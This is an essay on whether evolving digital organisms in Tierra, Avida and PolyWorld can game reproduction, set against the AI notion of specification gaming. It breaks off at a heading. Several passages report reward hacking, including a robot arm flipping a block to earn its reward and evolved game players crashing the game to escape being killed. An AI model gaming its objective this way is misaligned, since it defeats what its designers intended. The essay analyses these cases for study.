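# Is self-replication an objective that digital organisms can game?

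## How Tierra, Avida and PolyWorld run, and what specification gaming means

Digital organisms are programs or simulated creatures that reproduce, with variation, inside a computer world. Researchers in artificial life, which tries to create lifelike processes in software and other artificial media, have run such worlds since around 1990. They mostly use them to study evolution, because they can rerun history, read every genome and change one rule at a time. This report covers three of these worlds. In Tierra and Avida, the organisms are short computer programs that copy themselves. In PolyWorld, they are simulated animals with small neural networks for brains.

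Some of these worlds have no set target. Organisms that copy themselves more become more common, and the results have often surprised the worlds' builders. Tierra produced parasites, for example, and PolyWorld produced cannibals. Some of these cases now appear on lists of specification gaming, a term from AI research for behaviour that satisfies an objective as written but not as intended. But an objective can be gamed only if someone holds it or it exists somewhere in the code, and it isn't obvious where to find one in a world with no set target.

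### Breeding and natural selection inside a computer

Evolution needs replication, variation and selection, and a computer can supply all three. Copying a data structure in memory is replication, and randomly changing a few of its elements is variation. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of 32 anecdotes from researchers whose evolution experiments surprised them, distinguishes two forms of selection.

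In artificial selection, the experimenter decides in advance what counts as good, as horse breeders do when they mate the fastest animals. The digital version uses a fitness function, a formula that scores each individual and so determines which ones breed. In an example from Lehman and colleagues, the experimenter measures how far each candidate controller walks a legged robot before it falls, then breeds the ones that got furthest, hoping that their offspring will get further still. Engineers mostly work this way because they want a particular product.

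In natural selection, the organisms compete for something finite, such as artificial nutrients, the processor cycles they need to run their copying code, or the storage space for the copies. Variants that leave more descendants become more common, with no formula or target guiding the process. Researchers who set up experiments like this usually want to learn about evolution rather than develop a product.

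In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the biologist Thomas Ray made a slightly different distinction, based on what does the copying. In most evolutionary simulations of the time, the genome was a passive data structure that the simulator mutated, selected and copied. Ray argued that such a simulator must also fix the mechanism of selection beforehand, so the organisms are not free to "invent their own fitness functions". He wrote Tierra to create organisms that copied themselves.

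### Tierra

Tierra is a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. Ray added this layer partly because a self-copying, mutating program in real machine code might become a virus that nobody could eradicate. Real machine languages are also brittle, meaning almost any random change to a working program breaks it. So he designed a language whose programs would survive mutation better. It has 32 instructions, the same order of magnitude as the number of symbols in the genetic code, and none of them includes a numeric argument.

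Tierra's world is a block of memory that holds 60,000 instructions, which Ray called the soup. He began each run by placing one organism in it, a hand-written program of 80 instructions known as the ancestor. He had written the ancestor to debug the simulator, and the only ability he designed into it was copying itself.

The copying relies on finding locations in memory by matching patterns. In an ordinary machine language, a jump instruction gives the exact address of its destination. In Tierra, a jump is followed by a short pattern made of two kinds of do-nothing instruction, written as 0 and 1, and the system searches outward in both directions for the nearest complementary pattern. A jump followed by 0001 therefore lands on the nearest 1110. Ray called this addressing by template and took the idea from proteins, which find each other by matching shapes instead of using coordinates. Of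 the ancestor's 80 instructions, 48 are do-nothing instructions used in these patterns.

To reproduce, the ancestor finds the patterns that mark its beginning and end, and subtracts one address from the other to get its length. It requests a free block of memory of that length. It then calls its copy procedure, which also has a marker pattern, to copy the genome into the block one instruction at a time. A final instruction splits off the copy, which gets its own virtual processor and starts to run. The first copy takes 839 executed instructions and each later one takes 813, because the parent doesn't measure itself again.

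In Tierra, only the organism itself can write to the block it was born with and the block where it is building a copy, but any organism can read or execute the code there. If a template search runs past the end of an organism, it can land in a neighbour's code, and the processor continues from there. Ray generally capped the search at 200 to 400 instructions, which is several genomes' length in either direction. Tierra's parasites depend on this access to other organisms' code.

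Two parts of the operating system most affect which organisms reproduce and which die. One is the slicer, a circular queue that gives each organism a short turn on the real processor. The experimenter sets the length of the turn. If every organism gets the same number of instructions, short genomes have an advantage because they take fewer instructions to copy. If the turn grows in proportion to genome length, size makes no difference, and if it grows faster than that, long genomes have the advantage.

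The other part is the reaper. Without deaths the soup would fill up and freeze, so once it is about 80% full, the reaper starts killing the organism at the head of a second queue. Newborns join this queue at the tail. An organism moves one place towards the head when it executes an instruction wrongly, unless the organism in front has made more errors. It moves one place back when it correctly executes either of two instructions that are hard to execute without an error. Badly broken programs therefore die early, and for the rest the chance of death rises with age. The reaper frees a dead organism's memory but leaves its code in place.

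Variation has several sources. Bits flip at random anywhere in the soup, about once per 10,000 instructions executed, and more often during copying, about once per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Instructions also occasionally misfire, so that an operation that should add one adds two or nothing.

Starting from a single ancestor, the soup reaches the reaper's threshold after about 400,000 executed instructions, when it holds about 375 organisms. Organisms then turn over quickly, and early on most of them reproduce only once before they die. Tierra never computes how good an organism is. The closest thing to a score is the reaper's count of errors, which only changes an organism's place in the queue for removal.

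### Avida

Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida at the California Institute of Technology in 1993. According to *Ontology for the Avida digital evolution platform*, it is the most widely used software for research in digital evolution. Its organisms are also self-copying programs, and they live on a grid whose edges wrap around. Each cell holds at most one organism, which has its own virtual processor and protected memory, so by default organisms can't run a neighbour's code as Tierran parasites do. Organisms compete for cells and processor time.

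*Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations* (LaBar and Adami, 2016) describes both kinds of competition. When an organism divides, its offspring goes by default into one of the nine cells in the parent's neighbourhood, though LaBar and Adami let it go anywhere on the grid to mimic a well-stirred population. If the grid is full, the offspring replaces the occupant of its cell, however well that occupant was doing. An organism also dies of old age if it executes twenty times as many instructions as its genome contains without dividing.

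Processor time is where organisms can gain on each other. Avida measures time in updates, and in each update it hands out 30 instruction executions per organism on average. The shares depend on a number called merit. Organisms with equal merit get equal shares, and an organism with twice the merit of its neighbour executes twice as many instructions in the same time. How many executions it needs to make one copy is its gestation time. Dividing one number by the other gives an estimate of fitness:

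$$w \approx \frac{\text{merit}}{\text{gestation time}}$$

Merit represents how fast the program runs, and gestation time how much execution it needs to copy itself, so the ratio of merit to gestation time is a rate of reproduction. The lab book for Avida-ED, a teaching version of Avida, calls these quantities "energy acquisition rate" and "offspring cost", and states that their ratio equals the rate at which the organism produces offspring.

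Avida's fitness, $w$, measures how fast an organism already reproduces, whereas a fitness function, like the robot's walking distance, determines which individuals reproduce. LaBar and Adami stress that fitness in Avida is implicit. Nobody assigns it to a genome beforehand, and the only way to learn it is to run the organism through its life cycle, much as a microbiologist has to grow two strains of bacteria together to find out which outcompetes the other.

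That doesn't settle the matter, because in most Avida experiments merit depends on tasks that the researcher has chosen as well as on the organism's own copying. The environment supplies random binary numbers, which an organism can read and manipulate before writing out a result. If the result matches a logic operation on the researcher's list, the software multiplies the merit of the organism's offspring by a factor that the researcher has set. LaBar and Adami used a common list of nine operations. Performing NOT, which flips every bit, doubles merit. The largest factor is 32, for an operation that tests whether two inputs agree bit by bit. Each task is rewarded once per generation. The product of the nine factors is $2^{25}$, or about 33 million.

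A made-up example shows how the experimenter's reward settings can determine whether a mutation spreads. Suppose an organism needs 200 executed instructions to copy itself, and a mutant carries extra code that performs NOT but raises the figure to 240. With the reward on, the mutant's merit doubles while its gestation time grows by a fifth, so its fitness is about 1.67 times the original's and its descendants should spread. With the reward off, its merit stays the same, it reproduces a sixth more slowly, and selection works against it.

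The claim that Avida scores nothing is true only when the task rewards are off. An organism's success then depends simply on how fast it replicates, according to *Evolvability tradeoffs in emergent digital replicators* (2015). The standard set-up has the rewards on. *Evolution of genetic organization in digital organisms* describes the resulting mixture as an intrinsic criterion, self-reproduction, plus an extrinsic fitness landscape that the researcher provides.

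### PolyWorld

PolyWorld looks more like an early video game. Its author, Larry Yaeger, then at Apple Computer, described it in *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* as a kind of electronic primordial soup that starts at a much higher level of organisation than chemistry. The world is a flat plane, sometimes with a few barriers across it, where pieces of food appear at random. The organisms are coloured polygons, each with a neural network whose wiring follows from its genome. The network's main input is sight. The software draws the world from the organism's position and feeds a strip of the pixels into the network. The network's seven outputs control eating, mating, fighting, moving, turning, the width of the organism's field of view, and the brightness of a patch on its front.

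An organism uses energy for every action and for every neuron and connection in its brain. It gets energy back by eating, which requires overlapping a piece of food. Fighting requires overlapping another organism, and the damage depends on how strongly the attacker's fight neuron is firing and on the attacker's size, strength and health. Yaeger gave each organism two stores of energy, one for health and one for its value as food. An attack drains only the health store. An organism whose health reaches zero dies and turns into a piece of food that still contains the other store, so an attacker can gain energy by killing an organism and eating it.

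To reproduce, two organisms must overlap, and the mating neuron of each must fire above a threshold. The software then mixes their genomes, mutates the result and grows a new organism from it. Each parent gives the offspring part of its energy. Yaeger added this requirement after early runs in which cannibals lived off offspring that their parents had produced without giving up any energy.

In PolyWorld, a population that starts with random brains usually dies out, because most of the animals don't eat enough or don't meet. Yaeger therefore added a temporary phase of artificial selection, in which an ad hoc fitness function gives credit for eating, mating, living a full life span, dying with energy in reserve, and moving, with an adjustable weight on each. If deaths push the population below a set minimum during this phase, the software creates an organism with a random genome, crosses two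 from a table of the fittest so far, or occasionally puts the best organism so far back into the world unchanged.

The phase ends when the organisms replace their own losses by mating. Yaeger calls this a Successful Behavior Strategy, and from then on "there is no fitness function except survival". Some runs reach this point with the first random population and never use the fitness function to create organisms. Others never reach it, and Yaeger counts them as failures. The software can keep computing the fitness score afterward, because it also uses the score to choose which organisms' brains to display, but the score no longer affects which organisms breed.

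### What specification gaming means

The term "specification gaming" comes from research on AI systems that learn from reward. In a 2020 post titled *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind define it as "behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They had collected around 60 examples by then. In one, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, so they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm instead earned the reward by flipping the red block over, which put its bottom face on top.

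The definition has three parts, and a case needs all of them.

Specification gaming requires a literal specification. In the Lego example this is a reward formula, but Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" broadly, to include the choice of training environment and any auxiliary rewards. They also count cases where an agent exploits a simulator bug, such as a simulated robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, because the designers assumed the simulated physics was sound when they specified the task. On this reading, a specification can include things nobody thought of as instructions.

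Specification gaming requires an outcome that someone intended. Here, the researchers wanted a stack of blocks, but the code did not fully specify that goal, so the arm could meet the code's requirements without doing what they wanted.

The behaviour must also satisfy the specification while missing the intention. An arm that knocked both blocks off the table would not be gaming, because it would satisfy neither. Behaviour that satisfies both isn't gaming either, however strange the method. Krakovna and colleagues mention Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its match against Lee Sedol. The move astonished human experts, but it was the sort of thing AlphaGo's makers hoped for. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum between such welcome surprises and the flipped block, and they concede that there is no objective way to tell the two apart.

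A textbook case of specification gaming in digital evolution comes from artificial selection. In the early 1990s Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, bred virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with simple neural networks driving the joints. For movement on land, he scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, and the high scorers had the most offspring. He was hoping for legs, or perhaps something snakelike. According to Lehman and colleagues, the creatures instead grew tall and rigid and fell over, turning their height into speed, and some added a somersault at the end to travel further. Sims fixed this by running the simulation without friction or muscle force until each creature had collapsed and its centre of mass had stopped sinking, and only then measuring its speed. His web page *Evolved Virtual Creatures* shows the results and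 links to a reel of outtakes, which he describes as "unexpected methods of cheating".

In this case, the specification was the speed formula, the intended outcome was an animal that could walk or crawl, and a falling tower scored well on the formula without doing either. Tierra has no such formula, and neither does PolyWorld once its population sustains itself, so anyone who claims that a parasite or a cannibal gamed something has to say what the specification and the intended outcome were. One answer is that reproduction is the specification, an implicit objective in any world where copying decides what persists, and that parasites and cannibals satisfy it in ways nobody wanted. Another is that they game the designers' hopes, such as Ray's hope that Tierra would set off a growth in diversity and complexity like that of the Cambrian explosion, when most of the major animal groups appeared.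 The third is that nothing gets gamed, because natural selection without a fitness function contains no objective for an organism to satisfy.

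## The view that reproduction is the objective and gets gamed

Natural selection alone determines which organisms spread in Tierra, and in PolyWorld once the animals can sustain their own numbers. This kind of success is sometimes called endogenous fitness because it comes from births and deaths inside the world, not from an outside formula. If endogenous fitness counts as an objective, a cannibal might game it just as Sims's falling towers gamed his speed formula.

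### Loopholes in the rules of a world

The best argument for this view is that a person wrote the rules. A PolyWorld animal leaves descendants by using energy on some activities and gaining it from others, and Yaeger decided how much each activity uses or returns. Many of those decisions are numbers in the worldfile, which the simulator reads when it starts, including the energy each behaviour uses, the rate at which food grows, and the smallest and largest possible bodies. Whoever chooses these numbers also affects which ways of life will spread, often without realising it. If one of the numbers is a mistake, animals that benefit from it will multiply, just as Sims's towers multiplied because his formula counted falling as speed.

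The programmers also responded in the same way. Sims worked out why his towers did well and changed how he measured speed, and Yaeger worked out why his cannibals did well and changed how much energy it took to produce offspring. It would be odd to say that only one of them was closing a loophole.

On this view it doesn't matter much that Yaeger never wrote "reproduce" as a goal. Krakovna and colleagues count exploits of simulator bugs as specification gaming, although those bugs aren't written into the reward formula. Some artificial life researchers come close to treating reproduction as part of the specification. In *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016) define the minimal criterion as the least an organism must do for its lineage to continue. They write that the criterion on Earth is in effect to survive and make a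 physical copy of oneself, and that this is one of a vast range of possible criteria. If so many criteria are possible, copying oneself looks like something a designer chose.

Yaeger himself described PolyWorld in similar terms. He wrote that it can be seen as "a somewhat complex energy balancing problem", in which the fittest organism is the one that best learns to eat and to pass on its genes by mating.

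### The indolent cannibals

PolyWorld also produced the example that suits this view best. An animal's energy bill at each step of simulated time adds up the charges for its actions and its brain, plus a fixed amount, and multiplies the total by its strength:

$$E = s\left(\sum_{b} c_b\,a_b + E_{\text{brain}} + E_{\text{fixed}}\right)$$

Here $a_b$ is the activation of the neuron for behaviour $b$, between 0 and 1, $c_b$ sets how much energy that behaviour uses, and $s$ is the animal's strength, usually between 0.5 and 2. A strong animal therefore uses more energy for everything, including its brain.

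Mating is one of the seven behaviours, so it uses energy, but the sum doesn't include the energy a newborn starts with. In early versions of PolyWorld, the parents didn't lose that energy in any other way, so each birth added energy to the world. Any animal that died became food, so parents could mate, kill the newborn and eat it to get that energy. Yaeger called this "an essentially free energy source".

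A made-up example shows how much the rule mattered. Suppose two parents spend a total of 10 units of energy on mating and then killing and eating a newborn that contains 50 units. If the birth takes no energy from them, they gain up to 40 units. If they have to supply the newborn's 50 units themselves, they lose at least 10, because they can recover no more than they put in.

Yaeger called the animals that lived this way indolent cannibals, and they appeared in more than one simulation. They always stayed near their parents and offspring, and they mated, fought, killed each other and ate the dead. Yaeger described this as reducing their world to almost a single point. From above, a large colony looked like a continuous version of Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many neighbours they have.

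Yaeger's remedy was to make parents give newborns some of their remaining energy, with a gene setting the fraction. The software also plots the difference between the food energy entering and leaving the world, which should settle at zero if the world conserves energy. After the change, cannibalism occurred only occasionally, near the corners, where animals that couldn't steer well got stuck together anyway.

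The case appears in *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list compiled by Victoria Krakovna, the lead author of the DeepMind post. Its entry describes a species that mated mostly "in order to produce new children which could be eaten", or which could become mates and produce more edible children. Yaeger himself explains the behavior differently. The colonies still appeared when he removed the food that dead animals leave behind, and he concluded that the main evolutionary benefit of living in a heap was that mates were always close by, with the food supply second. In the text of a talk on the same system, *PolyWorld*, he calls "cannibal" somewhat of a misnomer.

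The colonies became rare when parents had to give each newborn some of their own energy, which may seem strange if food wasn't the main attraction. One possible explanation is that, when births took no energy from the parents, an animal in a crowd could mate again and again with little loss of energy, whether or not it ate the offspring. After the change, constant mating would have used up much more of its energy. Yaeger doesn't spell this out, and he doesn't say whether parents were giving up energy for offspring during the food test.

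This weakens the example somewhat. Staying close to potential mates is an ordinary way to reproduce, and it seems to have helped the cannibals more than eating their young did. But the free energy was still a mistake in the rules, and the cannibals benefited from it.

### Suffocating for energy

Krakovna's list has a second case of this kind, from *Species: Artificial Life, Real Evolution*, a computer game simulating a population of creatures that mutate and compete. The list quotes a 2018 post from the game's development blog, in which the programmer reported having to remove "a survival strategy where creatures could gain energy by suffocating themselves".

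The list has only that one line of evidence, with no explanation of how suffocation produced energy. The obvious guess is that a calculation meant to subtract energy from a creature for lack of oxygen added it instead. If so, the mistake resembles Yaeger's, since the simulation miscalculated energy and selection favoured creatures that benefited. This case is clearer than the cannibals in one respect, because living in a heap has an ordinary advantage even when energy is calculated correctly, but it is hard to think of any advantage in suffocating oneself without the mistake.

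### Where the gap would have to be

Gaming requires a difference between a score and what the score is for, as when Sims's towers scored well on speed without walking. Reproduction doesn't seem to allow such a difference. If we score a variant by how many descendants it leaves, and that is also what we care about, it can't do well on one and badly on the other. The cannibals scored well because they did reproduce.

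Births alone don't make a variant spread. Someone might object that many of the cannibals' offspring were eaten, so perhaps the gap is between their many births and their few lasting descendants. But suppose a pair of cannibals has twelve offspring and eats ten of them, while a pair of foragers has two and raises both. Each pair replaces itself, and neither variant gains on the other. The ten that were eaten can add to the number of lasting descendants only by feeding relatives that go on to breed, and those relatives' surviving offspring are already counted.

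There would be a gap to exploit if somebody rewarded births or matings directly, and PolyWorld does this during its start-up phase. An animal that mated constantly and ate its offspring could collect the credit for mating without helping to build a self-sustaining population, which would be a textbook case of gaming. However, Yaeger describes behaviour only from simulations in which the population became self-sustaining through mating. From then on the credit had no effect on which animals bred, although it may have helped to select the cannibals' ancestors.

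Even survival can be gamed when it stands for something else. *Specification Gaming Examples* describes a strategy game in which the researchers evolved computer players, and players that lost were more likely to be "killed". Several players evolved ways to crash the game, so they survived without winning, which presumably wasn't what the researchers wanted. The same could happen with most of the minimal criteria a designer might choose. If a designer hoping to select for good navigation lets organisms breed only after visiting a certain corner of the map, an organism born in that corner qualifies without navigating. The criterion that Soros and colleagues attribute to life on Earth is different, because it requires only that an organism survive and copy itself, and these don't stand for some other goal.

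### Winning at tennis

A defender could say that this asks too much of the word "objective". Nobody has to write down that tennis players should try to win, and perhaps reproduction is part of evolution in the same way that winning is part of tennis. The biologist Daniel McShea discusses this comparison in *Evolutionary Success* (2023), a chapter about what it could mean to call a species successful. He writes that winning is implicit in tennis because it is built into the rules, psychology and organisation of the sport. Natural selection involves competition, and competition produces winners, so evolution may seem to have a built-in standard of success too.

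McShea sees several problems with this, one of which is that "success" is a term of praise. Someone who only wanted to describe what evolution does could talk about trends instead, so he suspects that people choose the word to put a positive spin on the trends.

He also thinks that we can't keep our own values out of the judgement. He imagines a species that expands by wasting resources and destroying its competitors, leaving its environment poorer and less diverse. The evolutionary process favours this species, but many of us would hesitate to call it successful because of values that have nothing to do with the process. People's reaction to the cannibals looks much the same, since the cannibals did what PolyWorld favoured and we still feel that something went wrong.

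Finally, even in tennis, winning isn't the only kind of success. Roger Federer could count as successful for his sportsmanship, and Venus Williams for inspiring people of colour to take up the game. McShea thinks that evolution likewise favours things other than fitness. He and the philosopher Robert Brandon have argued that diversity and complexity tend to increase even without selection, because accumulated accidents make organisms, and the parts within them, more different from one another. If an objective is whatever the process favours, evolution has several, which may conflict. This point is less of a problem for the view about digital organisms, because its defenders can say they mean only what selection favours.

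McShea allows talk of what nature "values", but only in quotation marks and only to mean what the process supports or promotes. Following the philosopher David Hume, he argues that an event such as a hiccup or a roll of thunder doesn't represent anything, so no standard of value follows from it logically, and claiming otherwise is a category mistake. Reproductive success in Tierra, where some organisms leave more descendants and the soup fills up with their copies, looks like an event of this kind.

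In tennis, by contrast, points stand for playing better than the opponent, so when a player wins by stalling until the opponent loses concentration, spectators can complain that it wasn't a proper win. Reproduction would be open to the same complaint only if it stood for something too. McShea's argument doesn't rule this out for digital organisms, because he is writing about life on Earth, which he takes to have no values of its own. People designed Tierra and PolyWorld, and a designer might intend reproduction to stand for something.

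### "In a biologically plausible manner"

This suggests a better reply to the objection that there is no gap. The defender can say that Yaeger wanted his animals to survive and reproduce in a biologically plausible way, and that the cannibals reproduced in an implausible one. Some versions of Krakovna's list may word the intended goal of such cases this way, but a copy from April 2024 gives each case a title, a description and references, and has no column for the intended goal.

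The reply does produce a gap between reproducing and reproducing plausibly, but only reproducing was ever in PolyWorld's rules. Before Yaeger changed the rules, a newborn's energy didn't have to come from its parents. Afterward, no parent could avoid contributing energy. So the cannibals never obeyed the letter of a rule about plausibility while breaking its spirit, because at first there was no such rule and later they couldn't break it.

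It is also hard to pick out the right behaviour by asking what is "biologically plausible". Plenty of real animals eat their young, but none can get energy from nowhere. The implausible part was therefore the energy accounting, and the colonies that still flared up in corners after the change were no less plausible than anything else in PolyWorld. Yaeger's other species weren't very lifelike either. His "frenetic joggers" ran straight ahead at full speed, always trying to eat and mate, in a world whose edges wrapped around. The edge runners circled the border of the world and fed partly on others that had died along the way, which Yaeger considered "a fairly good strategy". Both species reproduced too, and neither is on Krakovna's list. If reproduction were the objective and odd ways of achieving it counted as gaming, it is hard to see why the list should include the cannibals but not the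 joggers and edge runners.

The cannibals are a different case because Yaeger regarded free energy as a mistake. According to his description of the project, one of his three original motivations for PolyWorld was to create artificial life "as close as possible to real life". The developer of *Species* seems to have had a similar aim, since the title includes the words "Real Evolution" and the Steam page advertises a simulation built from the first principles of evolutionary science. These are good reasons for a designer to fix the energy accounts, but they don't affect an organism's success until the designer turns them into code.

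Specification gaming can occur even when the intended goal exists only in the designers' minds, as it did with the Lego stack. But those researchers wrote their reward formula to get a stack, and the arm failed to produce one. The PolyWorld cannibals, by contrast, reproduced well. If they failed at anything, it was at being lifelike, so the complaint against them is about Yaeger's hopes for PolyWorld.

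## The view that the designers' hopes get gamed

PolyWorld's rules favoured animals that reproduced, and nothing in them encoded Yaeger's wish for lifelike ones. A designer can also set up a world of self-copying programs because he expects copying to lead to something else, such as complex programs. If the programs keep copying themselves but never become more complex, they have done what the code favours without giving the designer what he wanted. So although there is no gap between reproduction and reproductive success, there may be one between reproduction and the designer's purpose.

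### What Ray wanted from Tierra

Ray is the best example of such a designer because he stated his purpose in print. He wrote in 1991 that his approach "aims to generate increasing diversity and complexity in a parallel to the Cambrian explosion". He was willing to call a system living if it replicated itself and was capable of open-ended evolution, meaning evolution that keeps producing new kinds of organism or new complexity. He wrote a replicator by hand instead of trying to recreate the origin of life, and tried to create the conditions that would set off the growth in diversity and complexity.

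Ray thought that organisms responsible for their own copying would find ways to exploit one another. Each would then have to adapt to the others as they evolved, and this process could reinforce itself and increase both diversity and complexity.

Ray also quotes a warning from Peter Cariani, a theorist of emergence, that devices of this kind wouldn't be useful for our purposes because their criteria for evaluating things might well diverge from ours. Ray seems to have taken this as a sign of success. In his view, a system that evolves new fitness functions has achieved the hardest kind of emergence.

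The early results were encouraging. One run of 2.56 billion instructions produced 1,180 different genome sizes, 367 of which reached at least five individuals. Some organisms also evolved to live off other organisms' code. Ray still described the work as a first step that fell far short of the Cambrian explosion.

His longest runs, of up to 2.86 billion instructions, had long periods in which little changed. In these runs he set the slicer so that an organism's turn on the processor grew in proportion to its genome, which favoured neither short genomes nor long ones. Genomes with 80-odd instructions dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions. Then, within one or two million instructions, genomes of roughly 400 to 800 instructions took over. After that, long periods in which one or two sizes dominated alternated with chaotic periods in which some organisms couldn't produce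 offspring of their own size.

Two of these communities died out soon after their dominant genomes had grown to between 700 and 1,400 instructions. Ray suggested that the genomes may have "melted". He had left the mutation rate unchanged, and longer genomes pick up more errors each time they copy themselves. At his usual rates, a copy of the 80-instruction ancestor contains an error about 3 to 8 per cent of the time, while a copy of a 1,000-instruction genome contains between 0.4 and 1 errors on average.

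In one run, where Ray had set the slicer to favour large organisms, genomes did grow without an obvious limit, passing 23,000 instructions. But in most runs with this setting, genome length levelled off in the upper hundreds, and a longer program isn't necessarily a more complex one.

*From Artificial Evolution to Artificial Life* (Taylor, 1999) describes Cosmos, a system related to Tierra that could hold several thousand self-reproducing programs. After a wide variety of experiments, Taylor concluded that models like this were lacking both theoretically and methodologically. The problems he lists with Tierra-like worlds include an organism structure that the designer fixes in advance, restricted ecological interactions, and no competition for matter or energy.

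Taylor was blunter two decades later, writing in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)* (2020) that Tierra produced complex and diverse organisms in its initial generations, but that after a while researchers saw no further significant innovations. He credits the lack of ongoing innovation in Tierra and similar systems with starting the field of research on open-ended evolution. The organisms in these systems continue to copy themselves successfully even after innovation stops.

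### An experiment on mutation rates

Researchers don't agree on a single cause of Tierra's stasis, so it is hard to say exactly how selection frustrated Ray's hopes. An experiment in Avida is more informative because it compares what selection produced with what would have worked best in the long run.

People who use evolution to solve problems have long hoped that selection would lead populations to adjust their own mutation rates to the level that gives the most adaptation. That level should be somewhere in between, because too much mutation breaks working programs and too little leaves nothing new to select.

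Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, started each run with 3,600 identical organisms with 100-instruction genomes and let them evolve for about 15,000 generations. In the first set of runs, they kept the mutation rate constant within each run and tested 15 rates, from one mutation per 100,000 genomes copied to ten mutations per genome, with 50 runs at each rate. Final fitness was highest at about 4.6 mutations per genome per generation.

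They then made the mutation rate heritable, with small random changes between parent and offspring. Some populations started at ten mutations per genome and others at one per thousand genomes. Both groups ended far below the best rate, and the ones that started high passed straight through it on their way down.

This greatly reduced how well the populations adapted. The experiment used the standard Avida set-up, in which an organism's speed doubled for each of 77 logic operations it evolved to perform. At the best constant rate, populations ended with an average fitness of about $10^{14.5}$ times their ancestor's. Populations with evolving rates reached about $10^{4.6}$ times if the rates started high and $10^{1.2}$ times if they started low. If all of these gains came from doublings, they would amount to about 48, 15 and 4 doublings.

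Clune and colleagues then put pairs of lineages in direct competition to find out why. The two lineages were identical except that one mutated at the best long-term rate and the other didn't mutate at all. The non-mutating lineage drove the other extinct in all 50 runs, in fewer than 40 generations. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so many of the mutating lineage's offspring were defective, while the non-mutating lineage's offspring kept working. The mutating lineage would have done better over thousands of generations if it had survived.

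Selection doesn't always do this. Clune and colleagues suspected that the trouble came from rugged fitness landscapes. A fitness landscape represents each possible genome as a place whose height is the genome's fitness, and it is rugged if a population has to cross a valley to get from one peak to a higher one. They tested this in a much simpler version of Avida, with genomes of ten letters, each A or B, and a fitness function that counted the letters. The function switched between two seasons every 300 generations so that the populations always had something to adapt to. The populations evolved close to the best mutation rate when the landscape had no valley or only a narrow one, but ended up orders of magnitude below it when the valley was wide.

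The outcome seems to depend on how long a useful mutation takes to appear. In one set of 250 contests on a landscape with a valley, lineages with a quarter of the best mutation rate took over the population 24 times. Clune and colleagues then repeated the contests with one member of the faster-mutating lineage already on the far side of the valley, and the slower-mutating lineages never took over.

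Results also differ between models. *Mutation Size Optimizes Speciation in an Evolutionary Model* describes work by Earl and Deem in which larger mutations became dominant among simulated proteins when the environment changed faster or more drastically. So evolution isn't always short-sighted about mutation, but in Avida it consistently was. Clune and colleagues varied the ancestor, the number of rewarded operations and the way mutation rates themselves mutated, and the rates were always too low.

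### Evolution's "agenda"

Lehman and colleagues cite the Avida result to support their general remark that evolution has its own "agenda" distinct from the programmer's. They say that evolution "turns off mutations entirely", which overstates the evidence, since the evolved rates were very low but not zero. Their main example, though, is bloat in genetic programming, a method of breeding computer programs to perform a task.

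Programs bred this way tend to grow until they slow the whole process down. Most of the extra length is junk, code that can be removed without changing what the program does. Junk doesn't make a program better at its task, but it spreads because it makes mutations less likely to hit the code the program needs. Suppose a program needs 20 instructions, and each of its offspring suffers one mutation at a random position. If the program contains nothing else, every mutation hits an instruction it needs. If it also contains 80 junk instructions, only a fifth of the mutations do, and the other offspring work exactly as their parent did.

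"Agenda" is a metaphor for the way a program's descendants can become common for reasons other than being good at the task. Junk code slows everything down and leaves fewer mutations that change what a program does, so further improvement takes many more generations.

Bloat in genetic programming supports the view that evolution can frustrate a designer's hopes. The experimenter writes a fitness function to get good programs, so it's clear what the breeding is for and how bloat gets in the way. But the example can't show that there is also an objective in worlds like Tierra, where nobody wrote such a function.

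### Disappointment and gaming

If organisms in Tierra gamed Ray's hopes, they satisfied some specification while missing his intention. Ray published his intention, but the specification is harder to identify because no rule in Tierra refers to diversity or complexity or rewards organisms for them.

A defender might answer that the whole world of Tierra is the specification. Ray chose the instruction set, the slicer and the reaper to get complexity, and Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of environment as part of a task specification. But the environments they have in mind contain an agent with a task, such as stacking blocks, that it can do well or badly, and no organism in Tierra has the task of making the soup diversify. Ray hoped the whole soup would diversify over billions of instructions, while the program that spreads at any moment is whichever copies itself best among its current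 neighbours.

Someone who clears a field and scatters seed, hoping for a wood, may get brambles. That is disappointing, but no one has cheated. If the landowner instead pays a contractor for every tree planted, and the contractor plants a thousand saplings too close together to survive, the contractor has met the terms of the deal but defeated its purpose. Tierra seems much more like the first case.

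The Avida experiment looks like a better candidate for gaming, because its standard set-up did contain a literal reward, the doubling of speed for each logic operation. But gaming should produce a high score and a bad result, as when the arm flipped over the Lego block. The populations with evolving mutation rates ended with fitness around ten orders of magnitude or more below that of the populations that Clune and colleagues held at the best rate, so they did badly on the measure they were supposedly gaming. Selection got stuck, which is a familiar failure of step-by-step search, and the reward didn't cause it.

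One could reply that the specification was really short-term fitness, and that the low-mutation lineages did win on that. This is true, but it again treats leaving more descendants as the objective, and these lineages achieved that. They missed a goal that people had for the population thousands of generations later, and nothing in the rules connected that goal to which organism won a 40-generation contest.

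The view also fits badly with the exploits that started the argument. Ray wanted organisms to evolve structures and processes that their creator hadn't designed or foreseen. Tierra's parasites, which lived off other organisms' code, did this, and he reported them as a success. The stasis that came later fell short of his hopes, but it didn't involve an exploit. So if gaming means frustrating the designer's hopes, the stasis counts as gaming and the parasites don't, which is close to the opposite of what people usually mean by the term.

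Stasis also has no obvious loophole to close, unlike Sims's speed formula. Taylor mostly criticizes Tierra-like worlds for what they lack, such as competition for matter and richer ways for organisms to interact. Adding these might help, but it would mean building a different world, and nobody could be sure in advance that innovation would continue in it.

### Making complexity the score

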